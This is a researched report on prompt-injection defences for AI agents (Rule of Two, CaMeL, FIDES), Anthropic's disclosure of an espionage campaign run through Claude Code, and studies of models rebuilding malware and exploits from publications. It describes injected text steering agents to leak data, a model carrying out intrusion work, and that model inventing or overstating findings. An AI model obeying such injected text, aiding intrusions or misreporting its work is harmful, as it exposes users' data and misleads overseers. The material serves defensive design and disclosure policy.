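The most useful rules against prompt injection limit which data may influence which actions. For example, text written by an outsider must never decide who receives a private file. This rule depends only on where the data came from and what it may influence, so a builder can write, enforce and test it without having seen an attack.

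### Why the rule belongs outside the model

The fix that keeps commands and data apart in a database does not work for language models. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, explain that it relies on the strict grammar of a query language, which natural language lacks. "Please send me the sales figures" is an instruction when the user types it, but when it appears in an email that the user wants summarised, the model should only report it. The wording alone does not distinguish the two cases, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

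Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data or by training a model to give the user's instructions priority. But Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements in which neither prompting nor further training reliably got models to separate instructions from data.

A filter built from known attacks, such as a list of forbidden phrases, depends on operational detail about those attacks and still misses new ones. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports in *New prompt injection papers* that researchers adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, including filters, and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

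David C quotes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger cannot open the user's files, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email should not be able to open them either. The same idea appears in Biba's integrity model from the 1970s, under which a program that reads untrustworthy data loses the right to authorise trusted actions.

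### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Taken strictly, the Willison and Bista rule would stop a mail assistant from opening any private file once it had read a single message from a stranger. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, allows more. It lists three capabilities:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state (alter something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking) or communicate externally.

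Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these. If a task needs all three, a human has to supervise the agent, for example by approving its actions, or the builder needs another reliable way to validate those actions. The limit covers the whole session because anything the agent has read stays in its context, the text from which the model predicts its output, and can affect what it does later. A new session starts with an empty context.

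Meta gives an example of each pair. A travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's private details, so a human confirms each booking. A research assistant browses freely and submits forms, but in an isolated browser that holds none of the user's logins. A coding agent works on internal systems with little supervision, but reads only material from authors the company trusts.

An agent can also change its pair partway through a session. It might search the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate at the moment it gains access to internal systems. The change has to be one-way, because whatever the agent read on the web is still in its context. To test this, a builder can make the switch and then check that attempts to send a message and to turn communication back on both fail.

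The rule builds on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which together let an attacker steal data. Meta's version adds the ability to change state, so it also covers an assistant that an outsider could trick into deleting files. Willison welcomed the addition but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled each pair of capabilities "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without access to private data.

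Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter to its user's security, such as files in a sandbox (an environment isolated from real systems). Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply meets the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on the word "sensitive". A company's public social media account holds little private data, yet an agent that posts from it and reads strangers' comments could badly embarrass the company. On Ayzenberg's reading, the account is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three capabilities. A builder who took B to mean only private data would count two. It is safer to list every system the agent can write to and treat each one as sensitive unless the company would be content to let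 a stranger control it.

### A mail assistant with one capability removed

Suppose a mail assistant has all three capabilities. It reads messages from outside the company, sees the user's private files and sends mail. The table shows the assistant with one capability removed at a time. Several of the tests use a marker, which is a made-up word that the tester can search for later.

| Capability removed | What this protects | What the user loses | Acceptance test |
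|---|---|---|---|
| Reading outside messages | The files and the outgoing mail, because no outsider's text reaches the model | Summaries of mail from strangers, including new customers | Send one marker from an unlisted address and another from a listed one. Pass if only the second appears in the model's input |
| Access to private files and the user's mail account | The files, old mail and the user's name | Any answer that draws on files or earlier mail | Use the assistant's credential to open a private file and to send from the user's address. Pass if both fail |
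| Sending without approval | The secrecy of the files, and the people who would receive the mail | Replies while the user is away | Submit a message without approval. Pass if it does not leave, and if an approved one does |

The first option depends on how the builder defines an outside message. If a colleague forwards a stranger's email, the stranger's text arrives under the colleague's name, so the property should refer to whoever wrote the text, not whoever sent it. Meta suggests this kind of filtering for its coding agent. The test needs a second part, in which a listed colleague forwards a message containing a marker written by an outsider. If the builder can't tell who wrote each part of a message, the assistant could skip forwarded and quoted text, but this would make it even less useful.

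Removing access to private data defeats most of the purpose of a mail assistant. This restriction suits a different job, such as answering general enquiries from a separate address using only public information. An enquiry may itself be private, but its sender already knows what it contains. The builder can start a new session for each message so that one customer's text never reaches another. To check this, a tester sends two enquiries, the first containing a marker, and confirms that the marker is absent from the model's input for the second.

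Most users would probably give up unattended sending, since the assistant can still read everything and draft replies. Meta would also let the assistant send mail to trusted recipients without approval. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to require approval for those messages too. A message to a coworker keeps the data inside the company, but a manipulated assistant could use it to ask the coworker to approve something dangerous or ignore a security alert, and the coworker would think the request came from the user.

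Approval has weaknesses too. Checking a draft is easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice assistant. Users may approve messages without reading them, and even a careful user can miss private data that isn't visible in the draft. A builder can address this last problem by requiring that a message contain nothing the approval screen did not show. The tester compares the sent message with the text on the screen, character by character.

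Data can also leave an assistant by routes other than mail. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, that let an outsider obtain private information from it. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes that effect in one sentence. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that data could leave without the user doing anything. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft fixed it, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

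The Rule of Two would have applied to EchoLeak because an outsider could influence the assistant, the assistant could see private data, and information could leave without human approval. A builder can conclude this from the attack's effect alone. The remedy is the approved list of destinations that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend, but it has to cover every outgoing connection a session could cause, including those triggered by displaying an answer on the user's screen. The tester therefore has to try an unapproved address from each part of the system.

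### Six patterns that separate reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues divide the assistant into parts so that the part that reads untrusted text cannot choose what happens next. This is less blunt than removing a capability from a whole session. They describe six patterns that apply the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

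In the *action-selector* pattern, the model only picks actions from a fixed list and does not receive their results. A shop's chatbot might match a customer's message to an action such as fetching a link to their last order or pointing them to the password settings.

*Plan-then-execute* is more flexible. The assistant writes down its tool calls before it reads any outside data, and then carries them out. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then write one email to the boss's address. Text in a calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the address, but it can change what the email says.

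With *map-reduce*, a separate model with no tools reads each document and can return only a tightly restricted value. For example, to collect a month's invoices, a system can use one model per file to answer yes or no to whether the file is an invoice, then email the files marked yes to the accounts department. At worst, a malicious file is wrongly counted as an invoice, but only if the system attaches the files without letting the model that sends the email read them.

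The *dual LLM* pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, gives tools to a privileged model that never receives untrusted text and uses a quarantined model without tools to read that text. If the task is to email an address given in a document, the quarantined model finds the address and stores it under a placeholder name. The privileged model uses only that name, and ordinary software fills in the address when the email is sent.

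In *code-then-execute*, the privileged model writes a complete program for the task, which specifies when a quarantined model should read something. The system then runs the program on the untrusted data.

The last pattern, *context minimisation*, deals with text from the user. A customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote might also try to talk it into a large discount. The system first turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's message from the context, so the model that writes the quote doesn't receive the attempt at persuasion.

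A tester can check all six without an attack text, because each one makes a claim about how the system is put together.

| Pattern | Check | What untrusted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Request an action that is not on the list and expect a refusal | Which of the listed actions runs |
| Plan-then-execute | Add a call after the system has saved the plan and expect a refusal | The content of the planned calls |
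| Map-reduce | Return a sentence where the system expects yes or no, and expect it to reject the sentence | The verdict on one document |
| Dual LLM | Put a marker in a document and confirm that it never reaches the privileged model | The stored value |
| Code-then-execute | Repeat the marker check, and confirm that the program cannot change once it is running | The values that the program handles |
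| Context minimisation | Put a marker in the user's message and confirm that the model writing the reply never receives it | The search that the system builds from the message |

The marker checks are stronger evidence than a run of failed attacks. If an ordinary word can't get from the document to the privileged model, an instruction can't either, however it's worded. But the tester has to cover every route between the two, including error messages and logs that the privileged model reads.

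Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a mail and calendar assistant to lose little usefulness if its plan is fixed in advance, because the choice and order of its actions rarely need to depend on what an outsider wrote. The plan does have to be flexible, since a request like "Tell my regular collaborators that I'm away next week" means sending an unknown number of emails to people the assistant has yet to identify.

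The patterns protect less when the user asks the assistant to reply to a message with the information its sender wants. The sender then legitimately influences what the assistant looks for, and may get more information into the reply than the user intended. Isolating the component that reads the message doesn't solve this, because that component also writes the draft and can see any private material the system gives it.

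Other assistants lose more. One that answers questions from a company's database can no longer check whether its results answer the question. A coding assistant that sees outside code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters, loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that builders can secure assistants made for a particular job, usually by combining patterns, but that nobody can yet give reliable guarantees for a general-purpose agent.

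### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced CaMeL, a working code-then-execute system. Suppose a user asks the assistant to email Dana a summary of the notes from Monday's meeting.

1. A planning model writes a short program. It sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The program finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Dana.
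2. When the program reaches the notes, a second model summarises them. This model has no tools, and its summary goes into a variable that the planning model never sees. An instruction in the notes could spoil the summary, but it could not add a step to the program.
3. The interpreter, which is the ordinary software that runs the program, attaches labels to each piece of data. The labels record where the data came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the labels of the notes.
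4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies. If Dana has no right to read the notes, the interpreter refuses to send the summary.

The fourth step covers cases that the fixed program does not. If the user had asked the assistant to send the summary to everyone listed in the notes, an outsider who had added their address to the notes would receive it without changing the program. A policy that lets the summary go only to people entitled to read the notes would stop this, as the account of CaMeL in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains.

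Labels are easy to test. The tester creates a harmless piece of data that only the user may read and tries to email it to Dana. The interpreter should refuse to send either the data or a summary of it. Refusing to send the summary confirms that labels survive processing. Once the tester adds Dana to the permitted readers, both messages should go through.

Most of the evidence on CaMeL comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines a set of attacks with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel. Narisetty and colleagues give CaMeL's published result as 77% of tasks completed with no successful injections, while the same kind of assistant completed 84% without CaMeL. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

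The share of tasks an agent completes under CaMeL depends heavily on the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's results for two models. CaMeL completed 74% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini but only 1.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's own system, TACIT, completed 64% of them with the same Gemini model, so the model was capable of most of them. Security varied far less. Out of 963 attacks on each model, one succeeded against o4-mini and none against Gemini.

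*SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL's released code and got a worse result. All 629 attacks failed, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the system the paper proposes. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their setup and had a competing system to promote, so CaMeL can probably do better than 30%. Its planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so the tool's description must state exactly what form the output takes. If a builder leaves that out, many tasks will fail for reasons unrelated to security.

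### Successors and deployments in 2026

CaMeL protects a single agent, but many companies now have one agent assign work to others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that protecting each agent separately is not enough. The first agent may include untrusted data in its request to a second agent. The label marking that data as untrusted is lost when the request is sent, so the second agent treats the whole request as coming from its user.

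Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains something a tool returned. A tester can check this by putting a harmless tool result into an instruction, which the interpreter should reject. Averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none against multi-CaMeL. The researchers switched off the policy checks for these runs, so the reductions came from the fixed programs and the separation of data from instructions.

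The drop in completed tasks seems to shrink as models improve. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced the share for those two models by less than one further point.

Stronger models are also better at resisting the benchmark's attacks on their own, and no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this result may reflect the benchmark's choice of attacks more than the model's resistance, since attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model in large tests.

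Narisetty and colleagues extend the same caution to CaMeL and similar systems, which researchers have tested mostly against fixed sets of attacks, where weak filters once looked strong. As a first step, they tried an attack adapted to Progent, a system that checks each tool call against written rules. Progent had cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This was one hand-written attack on one small model, so it is only weak evidence that such systems resist adapted attacks. CaMeL's design is a better reason for confidence, because an attacker who wants to add a step to its program has to find a fault in the interpreter rather than write more persuasive text.

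*SPA* (2026) extends the approach to assistants that keep material from one request to the next, so text saved today could cause harm next week. Its labels stay attached to whatever the assistant saves, and the planning model doesn't receive the saved content.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. This is hard because these agents normally look at the screen before each click, and the screen may show untrusted text. The planner therefore has to prepare for everything that might appear. Its plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, and many companies would not accept that loss.

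Builders can already use labels in a commercial toolkit. Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) that it had added a system called FIDES to its Agent Framework. FIDES gives each piece of content one label for whether it is trusted and another for whether it is private, and the labels follow the content through tool calls. It plans one action at a time, unlike CaMeL, and hides tool results from the planning model.

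Microsoft also describes prototypes for its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot CLI. In one scenario, an outsider's public request leads an assistant to publish material from a private code repository. Under the applicable rule, private content may not go to a public destination.

Labels help only if they are correct from the start. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES treats content as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. A builder should test for this by adding a harmless, unlabelled document and trying to use it in a restricted action. If the action goes through, the builder needs to change the default or label every source by hand.

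### What these rules cannot cover

Some tasks can't be planned before the assistant reads untrusted text. If a user asks it to do whatever a customer's email requests, for example, the plan depends on the email. The builder can offer the customer a short list of permitted requests, or have the user approve the plan after the assistant has read the email. A company that wants neither option will have to leave such tasks to its staff.

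A fixed plan may also contain choices, and false information can affect which one the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues found that their design stops outsiders from adding actions, but not from influencing which of the planned actions the agent takes. Policy checks help much more when an action has a clear meaning, such as sending a file to a named person, than when it is a mouse click, which might close a window or confirm a purchase. For agents that work by clicking, the builder can keep purchases and deletions out of the plan or require approval for each one.

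All the systems that use labels treat what the user types as trusted, so any outside text that people paste into their requests is mislabelled. An interface could have a separate box for pasted material and label its contents as untrusted, although some users will ignore the box.

The widest gap is misleading text that triggers no action. An applicant's CV might cause the isolated reader to report ten years of experience instead of two. The answer is a number, as the format requires, and the reader has no tools to misuse, so it passes every check in the system. A recruiter then invites the wrong person to interview. Similarly, a mail assistant might tell its user that a manager has approved an invoice when nobody has. If the user then makes the payment personally, no policy check can block it.

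Meta states that the Rule of Two does not protect against misinformation in an agent's answers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest linking each claim to the passage it came from, so the user can check it. A builder can test that the links exist and lead to the right document, but the user still has to read the passage, which takes some of the time the assistant was meant to save. A company could reasonably require users to make this check for payments and job offers, and accept the occasional wrong summary of a newsletter.

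## A misuse report that left out technical indicators

Rules that stop an outsider's text from steering an assistant do not help when the user is the attacker. The developer then has to notice the misuse, stop it and decide how much to tell others. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025), the best-known report of this kind, describes how a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and attributes to the Chinese state, used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic explained at length how the campaign ran but published no indicators of compromise, so other organisations had no traces to search for in their own records.

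### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, people chose the targets. In the next four, Claude mapped each target's systems, found and tested weaknesses, collected login credentials and used them to reach further systems, and extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value. The sixth phase is record-keeping, which Claude did throughout so that other operators could take over. People approved the move from mapping to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take.

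Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but did not explain what it counted. In one of its two worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and people spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and people spent five to twenty minutes. People's share of the time in these examples would be around 5%, so Anthropic must have used some other measure or included other work. The estimate also seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people did. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

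Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified at a congressional hearing on 17 December that the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

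Besides the indicators, Anthropic's report left out the prompts, the victims' names and the names of the attack tools, which it described only by type. It also gave no evidence for blaming China. At the hearing, Graham cited the network the group used to hide, its choice of targets, and working hours that matched the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks and national holidays.

### What the critics wanted, and Anthropic's reply

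CyberScoop quotes the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont as writing, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that organisations therefore could not tell whether they too had been victims. Murray contrasts the report with an advisory in which CISA and its foreign partners gave detailed indicators of Chinese state espionage.

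The technology news site The Stack quotes two more critics who write under pseudonyms. Kostas T complained that Anthropic had not given defenders a single indicator. A security specialist called djnn listed what such reports usually contain, including domain names, file fingerprints and the attackers' tools, and objected that little in this one could be verified. The Stack also notes that the security company Volexity had published indicators a month earlier for a suspected China-linked group that it thought was using language models.

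In SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, Mike Bell, the founder of the security company Suzu Labs, said Anthropic's account would be easier to verify with evidence such as indicators that independent researchers can analyse, statements from victims, and confirmation from a government. Bell added that the lack of such evidence did not make the account wrong.

Indicators would have settled only part of the argument, though. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security researcher Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. A server address can show that an attack happened and perhaps link it to a known group, but not whether Claude or a person chose the next command. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked for details that would bear on this, such as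 prompts, code samples, failures and how often people had to step in.

Beaumont also argued that the group used off-the-shelf methods that existing security products already detect. If so, the missing indicators did less harm, because a company with those products would have received an alert anyway. It still could not have told which alerts came from this campaign, and a company without those products would have received no alert.

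Anthropic said its purpose was to help industry, government and researchers strengthen their defences. The company did not answer requests for technical information, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). But Klein told CyberScoop that it was sharing indicators "within private circles", with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. He said it did not want to give them to the general public. Graham testified that the recipients included other leading AI developers, and asked for stronger channels between those developers and the government.

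So some defenders got the evidence, but a chemical manufacturer outside those circles had to rely on Anthropic to recognise it as a target and notify it.

### Four kinds of detail

A misuse report can include indicators, general techniques, attacker tools and the prompts used. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) describes the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks evidence by how hard it is for an attacker to change. File fingerprints are at the bottom because, although precise, they are easy to change. Network addresses and domain names come next, and tools and techniques are at the top. Paine and colleagues count all of these as indicators, but the table below lists techniques and tools separately.

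| Detail | Value to a defender | Uplift to an attacker | How fast it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | High for a possible victim, low for someone building an assistant | Almost none | Quickly for blocking, slowly for searching old logs |
| General techniques | High for both, because they suggest controls | Low when attackers already know them | Over years |
| Attacker tools | Moderate for names, high for code in specialists' hands | Almost none for the names of public tools, high for custom code | Over months or years |
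| Prompts | High for model developers, almost none for a possible victim | High while they work | When the developer changes the model or its safeguards |

An attacker can change a file's fingerprint with a trivial edit and can rent a new server. GTG-1002 had two months to do both by November, so blocking the addresses it used in September would probably have helped little. A company that had kept its September logs could still have searched them for those addresses.

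Other attackers would gain very little from the same addresses, which only identify machines that somebody else controls. A fingerprint can help a reader find a copy of the malicious file, and AI models may be able to rebuild malware from a published description, but GTG-1002 relied mostly on security tools that anyone can download.

The techniques were familiar too, and Graham testified that none was fundamentally new. The group's way of combining them was newer, but CyberScoop reports that researchers at New York University had built a similar system for ransomware earlier in 2025. Still, Anthropic published a diagram of the operation and explained how its parts fitted together. A competent programmer who lacked the idea, and so belonged in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", could have learned something from this material. It would probably help an attacker more than the indicators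 Anthropic withheld.

Naming a tool and publishing its code need separate decisions. A company that knows which public scanners the group used can run them against its own systems to see whether an alarm goes off, and attackers already know those scanners. But publishing the group's own software for directing Claude would have spared other attackers the hardest part of the work.

Prompts never reach the victim's network, so a possible victim can't search for them there. Developers of other models can use them to test their own safeguards, but a developer can send the prompts to those few companies privately. Easterly's request covers details that carry very different risks. Anthropic could have reported how often people intervened without helping anyone repeat the attack, but publishing a working prompt would have been riskier.

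Fear of uplift is thus a good explanation for the missing prompts and code, but a poor one for the missing indicators. Anthropic did not offer it as an explanation either, and Klein gave CyberScoop no reason beyond the company's preference. There are several other possibilities:

- Published indicators would have told the group which of its servers investigators had found.
- The authorities may have wanted time to investigate.
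- Some indicators may have pointed to victims, or to innocent companies whose computers the group had taken over.
- Anthropic could see how the group used Claude but not what happened inside the victims' networks, so it may have held fewer useful traces than a security company would.

Beaumont suspected that Anthropic did not want to be criticised for how ordinary the attack was. The public evidence doesn't favour any of these explanations over the others. The first two would justify a delay, but they become weaker as time passes. Anthropic could also have shared the indicators beyond its private circle without publishing them. Paine and colleagues describe the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how widely they may share information. With a label that allowed sharing within a defined community, an industry's security group could have warned the companies most likely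 to be on the list.

### Controls for two readers

Techniques were the only kind of detail that Anthropic gave in quantity, and it described them specifically enough to classify. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue of cyberattack techniques, lists 26 techniques and variants, nearly all based on Anthropic's report. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) counts 30, using Anthropic's internal data. The two lists may count differently, but the public report seems to have included most of the techniques Anthropic knew about.

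The table turns some of the disclosed facts into tests. The first two rows are for a company that runs an assistant that can execute commands, and the last three are for a possible victim. The company running the assistant also needs a list of approved network destinations, as NIST, NSA and CISA recommend, because GTG-1002 used Claude to reach other organisations' systems.

| Disclosed fact | Security property | Acceptance test |
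|---|---|---|
| Claude's work continued across sessions over several days | The monitor judges a user's sessions together | Label a harmless job as forbidden and spread it over three sessions. Pass if the monitor raises an alert about the whole job |
| Claude sustained several operations per second | No account exceeds a set rate without review | Send harmless requests above the limit. Pass if they stop and a reviewer receives an alert |
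| Claude tried stolen credentials on many systems | Each credential works only where its owner needs it | Try a test credential on every other system. Pass if all refuse it and the failures raise an alert |
| Claude created an account to keep its access | No new account appears without the security team's knowledge | Create one. Pass if the team receives an alert and can disable it |
| Claude downloaded data in bulk | No large export leaves without approval | Export a dummy table above the limit. Pass if the system blocks it |

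A company running an assistant will have trouble applying the second row, because Anthropic gave no figures for ordinary use. Legitimate coding agents may also carry out several operations per second, so the company would have to measure its own users' activity before setting a limit. The first row is also incomplete, because Anthropic reported that it had improved its classifiers but didn't say what they look for or how often they raise false alarms.

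Guru and colleagues describe a later safeguard that is easier to copy. Anthropic now uses a programme to verify people who ask for help with riskier security work that both attackers and defenders do. Its decision then depends less on how they word a request.

The durations are the most useful numbers for a possible victim. In Anthropic's first example, Claude went from scanning a target to exploring its internal systems in one to four hours. A company that reads its overnight alerts in the morning would be too late. It can test its response time by raising a harmless alert at 2 a.m. and timing how long someone takes to disable the account involved. A pass mark of one hour would match the fastest case Anthropic described.

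The report is much less help to a company that wants to know whether GTG-1002 attacked it. Graham's testimony and the ten-day investigation suggest that September 2025 is the month to search. The company could check that month's logs for unexplained accounts and large exports. If it found any, it would have to fix the security weakness regardless of who was responsible, but it could not tell whether that was GTG-1002, or what else to look for. Finding nothing would be only mildly reassuring, since the logs might not have recorded the activity.

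### What changed by September 2026

Guru and colleagues added some detail about GTG-1002 in June 2026, including the kinds of credentials it stole and the fact that it gathered tens of thousands of internal records from a victim. They gave no addresses or file fingerprints, and wrote that Anthropic continued to share indicators with government and industry partners.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is far more specific. It covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cyber section has case studies of six groups, and five of the six studies include lists of indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses and domain names. Anthropic also names malware, the operators' online handles and some of the public attack software they used. The case studies describe what the operators asked Claude to do but don't print their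 prompts.

The group without a list is GTG-10007, whose Chinese-speaking operators included two undergraduates. Anthropic did publish a list for GTG-20006, which it links to Russian state espionage, so a suspected state connection does not by itself prevent the company from publishing indicators. The change also does not explain why the earlier report had none. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a web page about the team's work, names governments, partners and the public as recipients of the team's findings "when relevant", but gives no rule for which details each should get.

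Outsiders can also check more of the new report. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had already described one of GTG-20006's methods in July 2026, so researchers can compare the two accounts.

The same group used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Fingerprints now become outdated faster as a result. Publishing one would do little to stop the next version, although it could still reveal an old infection.

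Anthropic also disclosed more about methods, and some of that is harder to justify. For example, it describes stage by stage how GTG-10007 automated its search for unknown flaws in network equipment. The group did this work in its own lab, where no defender could have observed it. Defenders need to know that one such process produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, because it means they have less time to install fixes, but the details of each stage are more useful to an imitator than to them.

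Other new facts directly suggest a control. Criminals stole the key that let a company's software use an AI service, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A company that runs an assistant holds similar keys, and can restrict each one to its own servers and set a daily spending limit. It can test the restriction by trying the key from an outside network and checking that the request is refused.

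## What AI models can rebuild from a published report or a security fix

One factor in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is whether readers have the skill to use what they learn. AI models make that skill less necessary, because someone can give a model a defensive publication and have it do the technical work. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro tested this with an article about a group's spying tools, and researchers at Anthropic tested it with fixes for flaws in Firefox and Windows.

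### A spying toolkit rebuilt from an article

Trend Micro published a technical analysis of the malware that a group called Earth Alux used for espionage. *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?* (Flores, Huq and colleagues, September 2025) describes an attempt to recreate similar software by giving this analysis to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 through a coding tool. The model readily wrote code that imitated several parts of the malware, first in one programming language and then in another. Models without safeguards are also free to download, so a refusal would have delayed the researchers only briefly.

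The researchers measured the outcome by judging for themselves how closely the code resembled the original. They found that the two were alike as far as the article had explained how the original worked. heise's *Vibe malware* likewise reports that the copy matched the original in every published detail. But someone with expertise would still have had to turn the code into a working tool.

This was a single case with no numerical score, so it can't show whether a different article would have revealed more or less. The researchers also don't describe trying the same task without the article. Claude might have written fairly similar spying software from general knowledge, in which case the article added little. Resemblance is also an imperfect measure of harm, since a close copy is harmless if it does not run, and a working program that looks nothing like the original can do a lot of damage.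 Resemblance matters more to investigators because, as Flores and colleagues point out, one group could copy another's published habits to shift the blame. This would fool anyone who identifies attackers only by their techniques or by indicators of compromise.

Criminals read such articles. Leaked messages from the ransomware group Conti include several discussions of them. Flores and colleagues still conclude that security companies should keep publishing, because the benefits to defenders far outweigh the risk, and that publishers should test how someone might misuse their descriptions. They did not measure the benefits, and a security company has a commercial interest in publishing its research. Testing is sound advice even if the benefits do not outweigh the risk, but they give no procedure for it.

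They also observed that more detailed reports lead to more accurate code. In a similar study at the network equipment maker Cisco, *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models up to six levels of published text about known software flaws, from a bare description to a full set of database entries, security notices and related material. Another model scored each draft attack program against a published one. Scores rose substantially when the researchers added the structured entry from the US government's vulnerability database, then levelled off. The researchers didn't run the drafts, so the scores reflect only the scoring model's assessment. Still, trimming the last few details from a long report may achieve very little, because a model can already use most of what remains.

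### Fixes for Firefox and Windows

After a software maker publishes a fix, it usually takes time for everyone to install it. During this delay, known as the patch gap, an attacker can compare the old program with the new one, find the flaw, and attack machines that still run the old one. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that this is easier than hunting for an unknown flaw because the attacker only has to read the old code, the new code and the maker's notes, and the changed lines tend to show where the flaw is.

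*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's models could do this work. An "N-day" is a flaw that the software's maker has disclosed and fixed but that still affects machines without the update. The researchers counted two outcomes: triggering the flaw, by making the old program crash on demand, and producing a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to gain powers its author should not have. The table shows the results for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

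| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18, in the part that runs JavaScript | 21, in the kernel (the core of the operating system) |
| Code supplied | The changed source code, and runnable versions from before and after the fix | Compiled versions from before and after, with a partial reconstruction of the source |
| Text supplied | The component's name and a severity rating | The public advisory, including the type of flaw and its severity |
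| Flaws triggered | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Cost | Not reported | About $2,200 to trigger the flaws and $15,700 for the exploits |

In the Firefox test, the researchers withheld the advisory (the notice in which a software maker describes a flaw), the original reporter's demonstration and the restricted discussion of the bug. They also removed Mozilla's own test for the flaw from the published fix. A real attacker would have had that test, so the Firefox result may understate what was possible.

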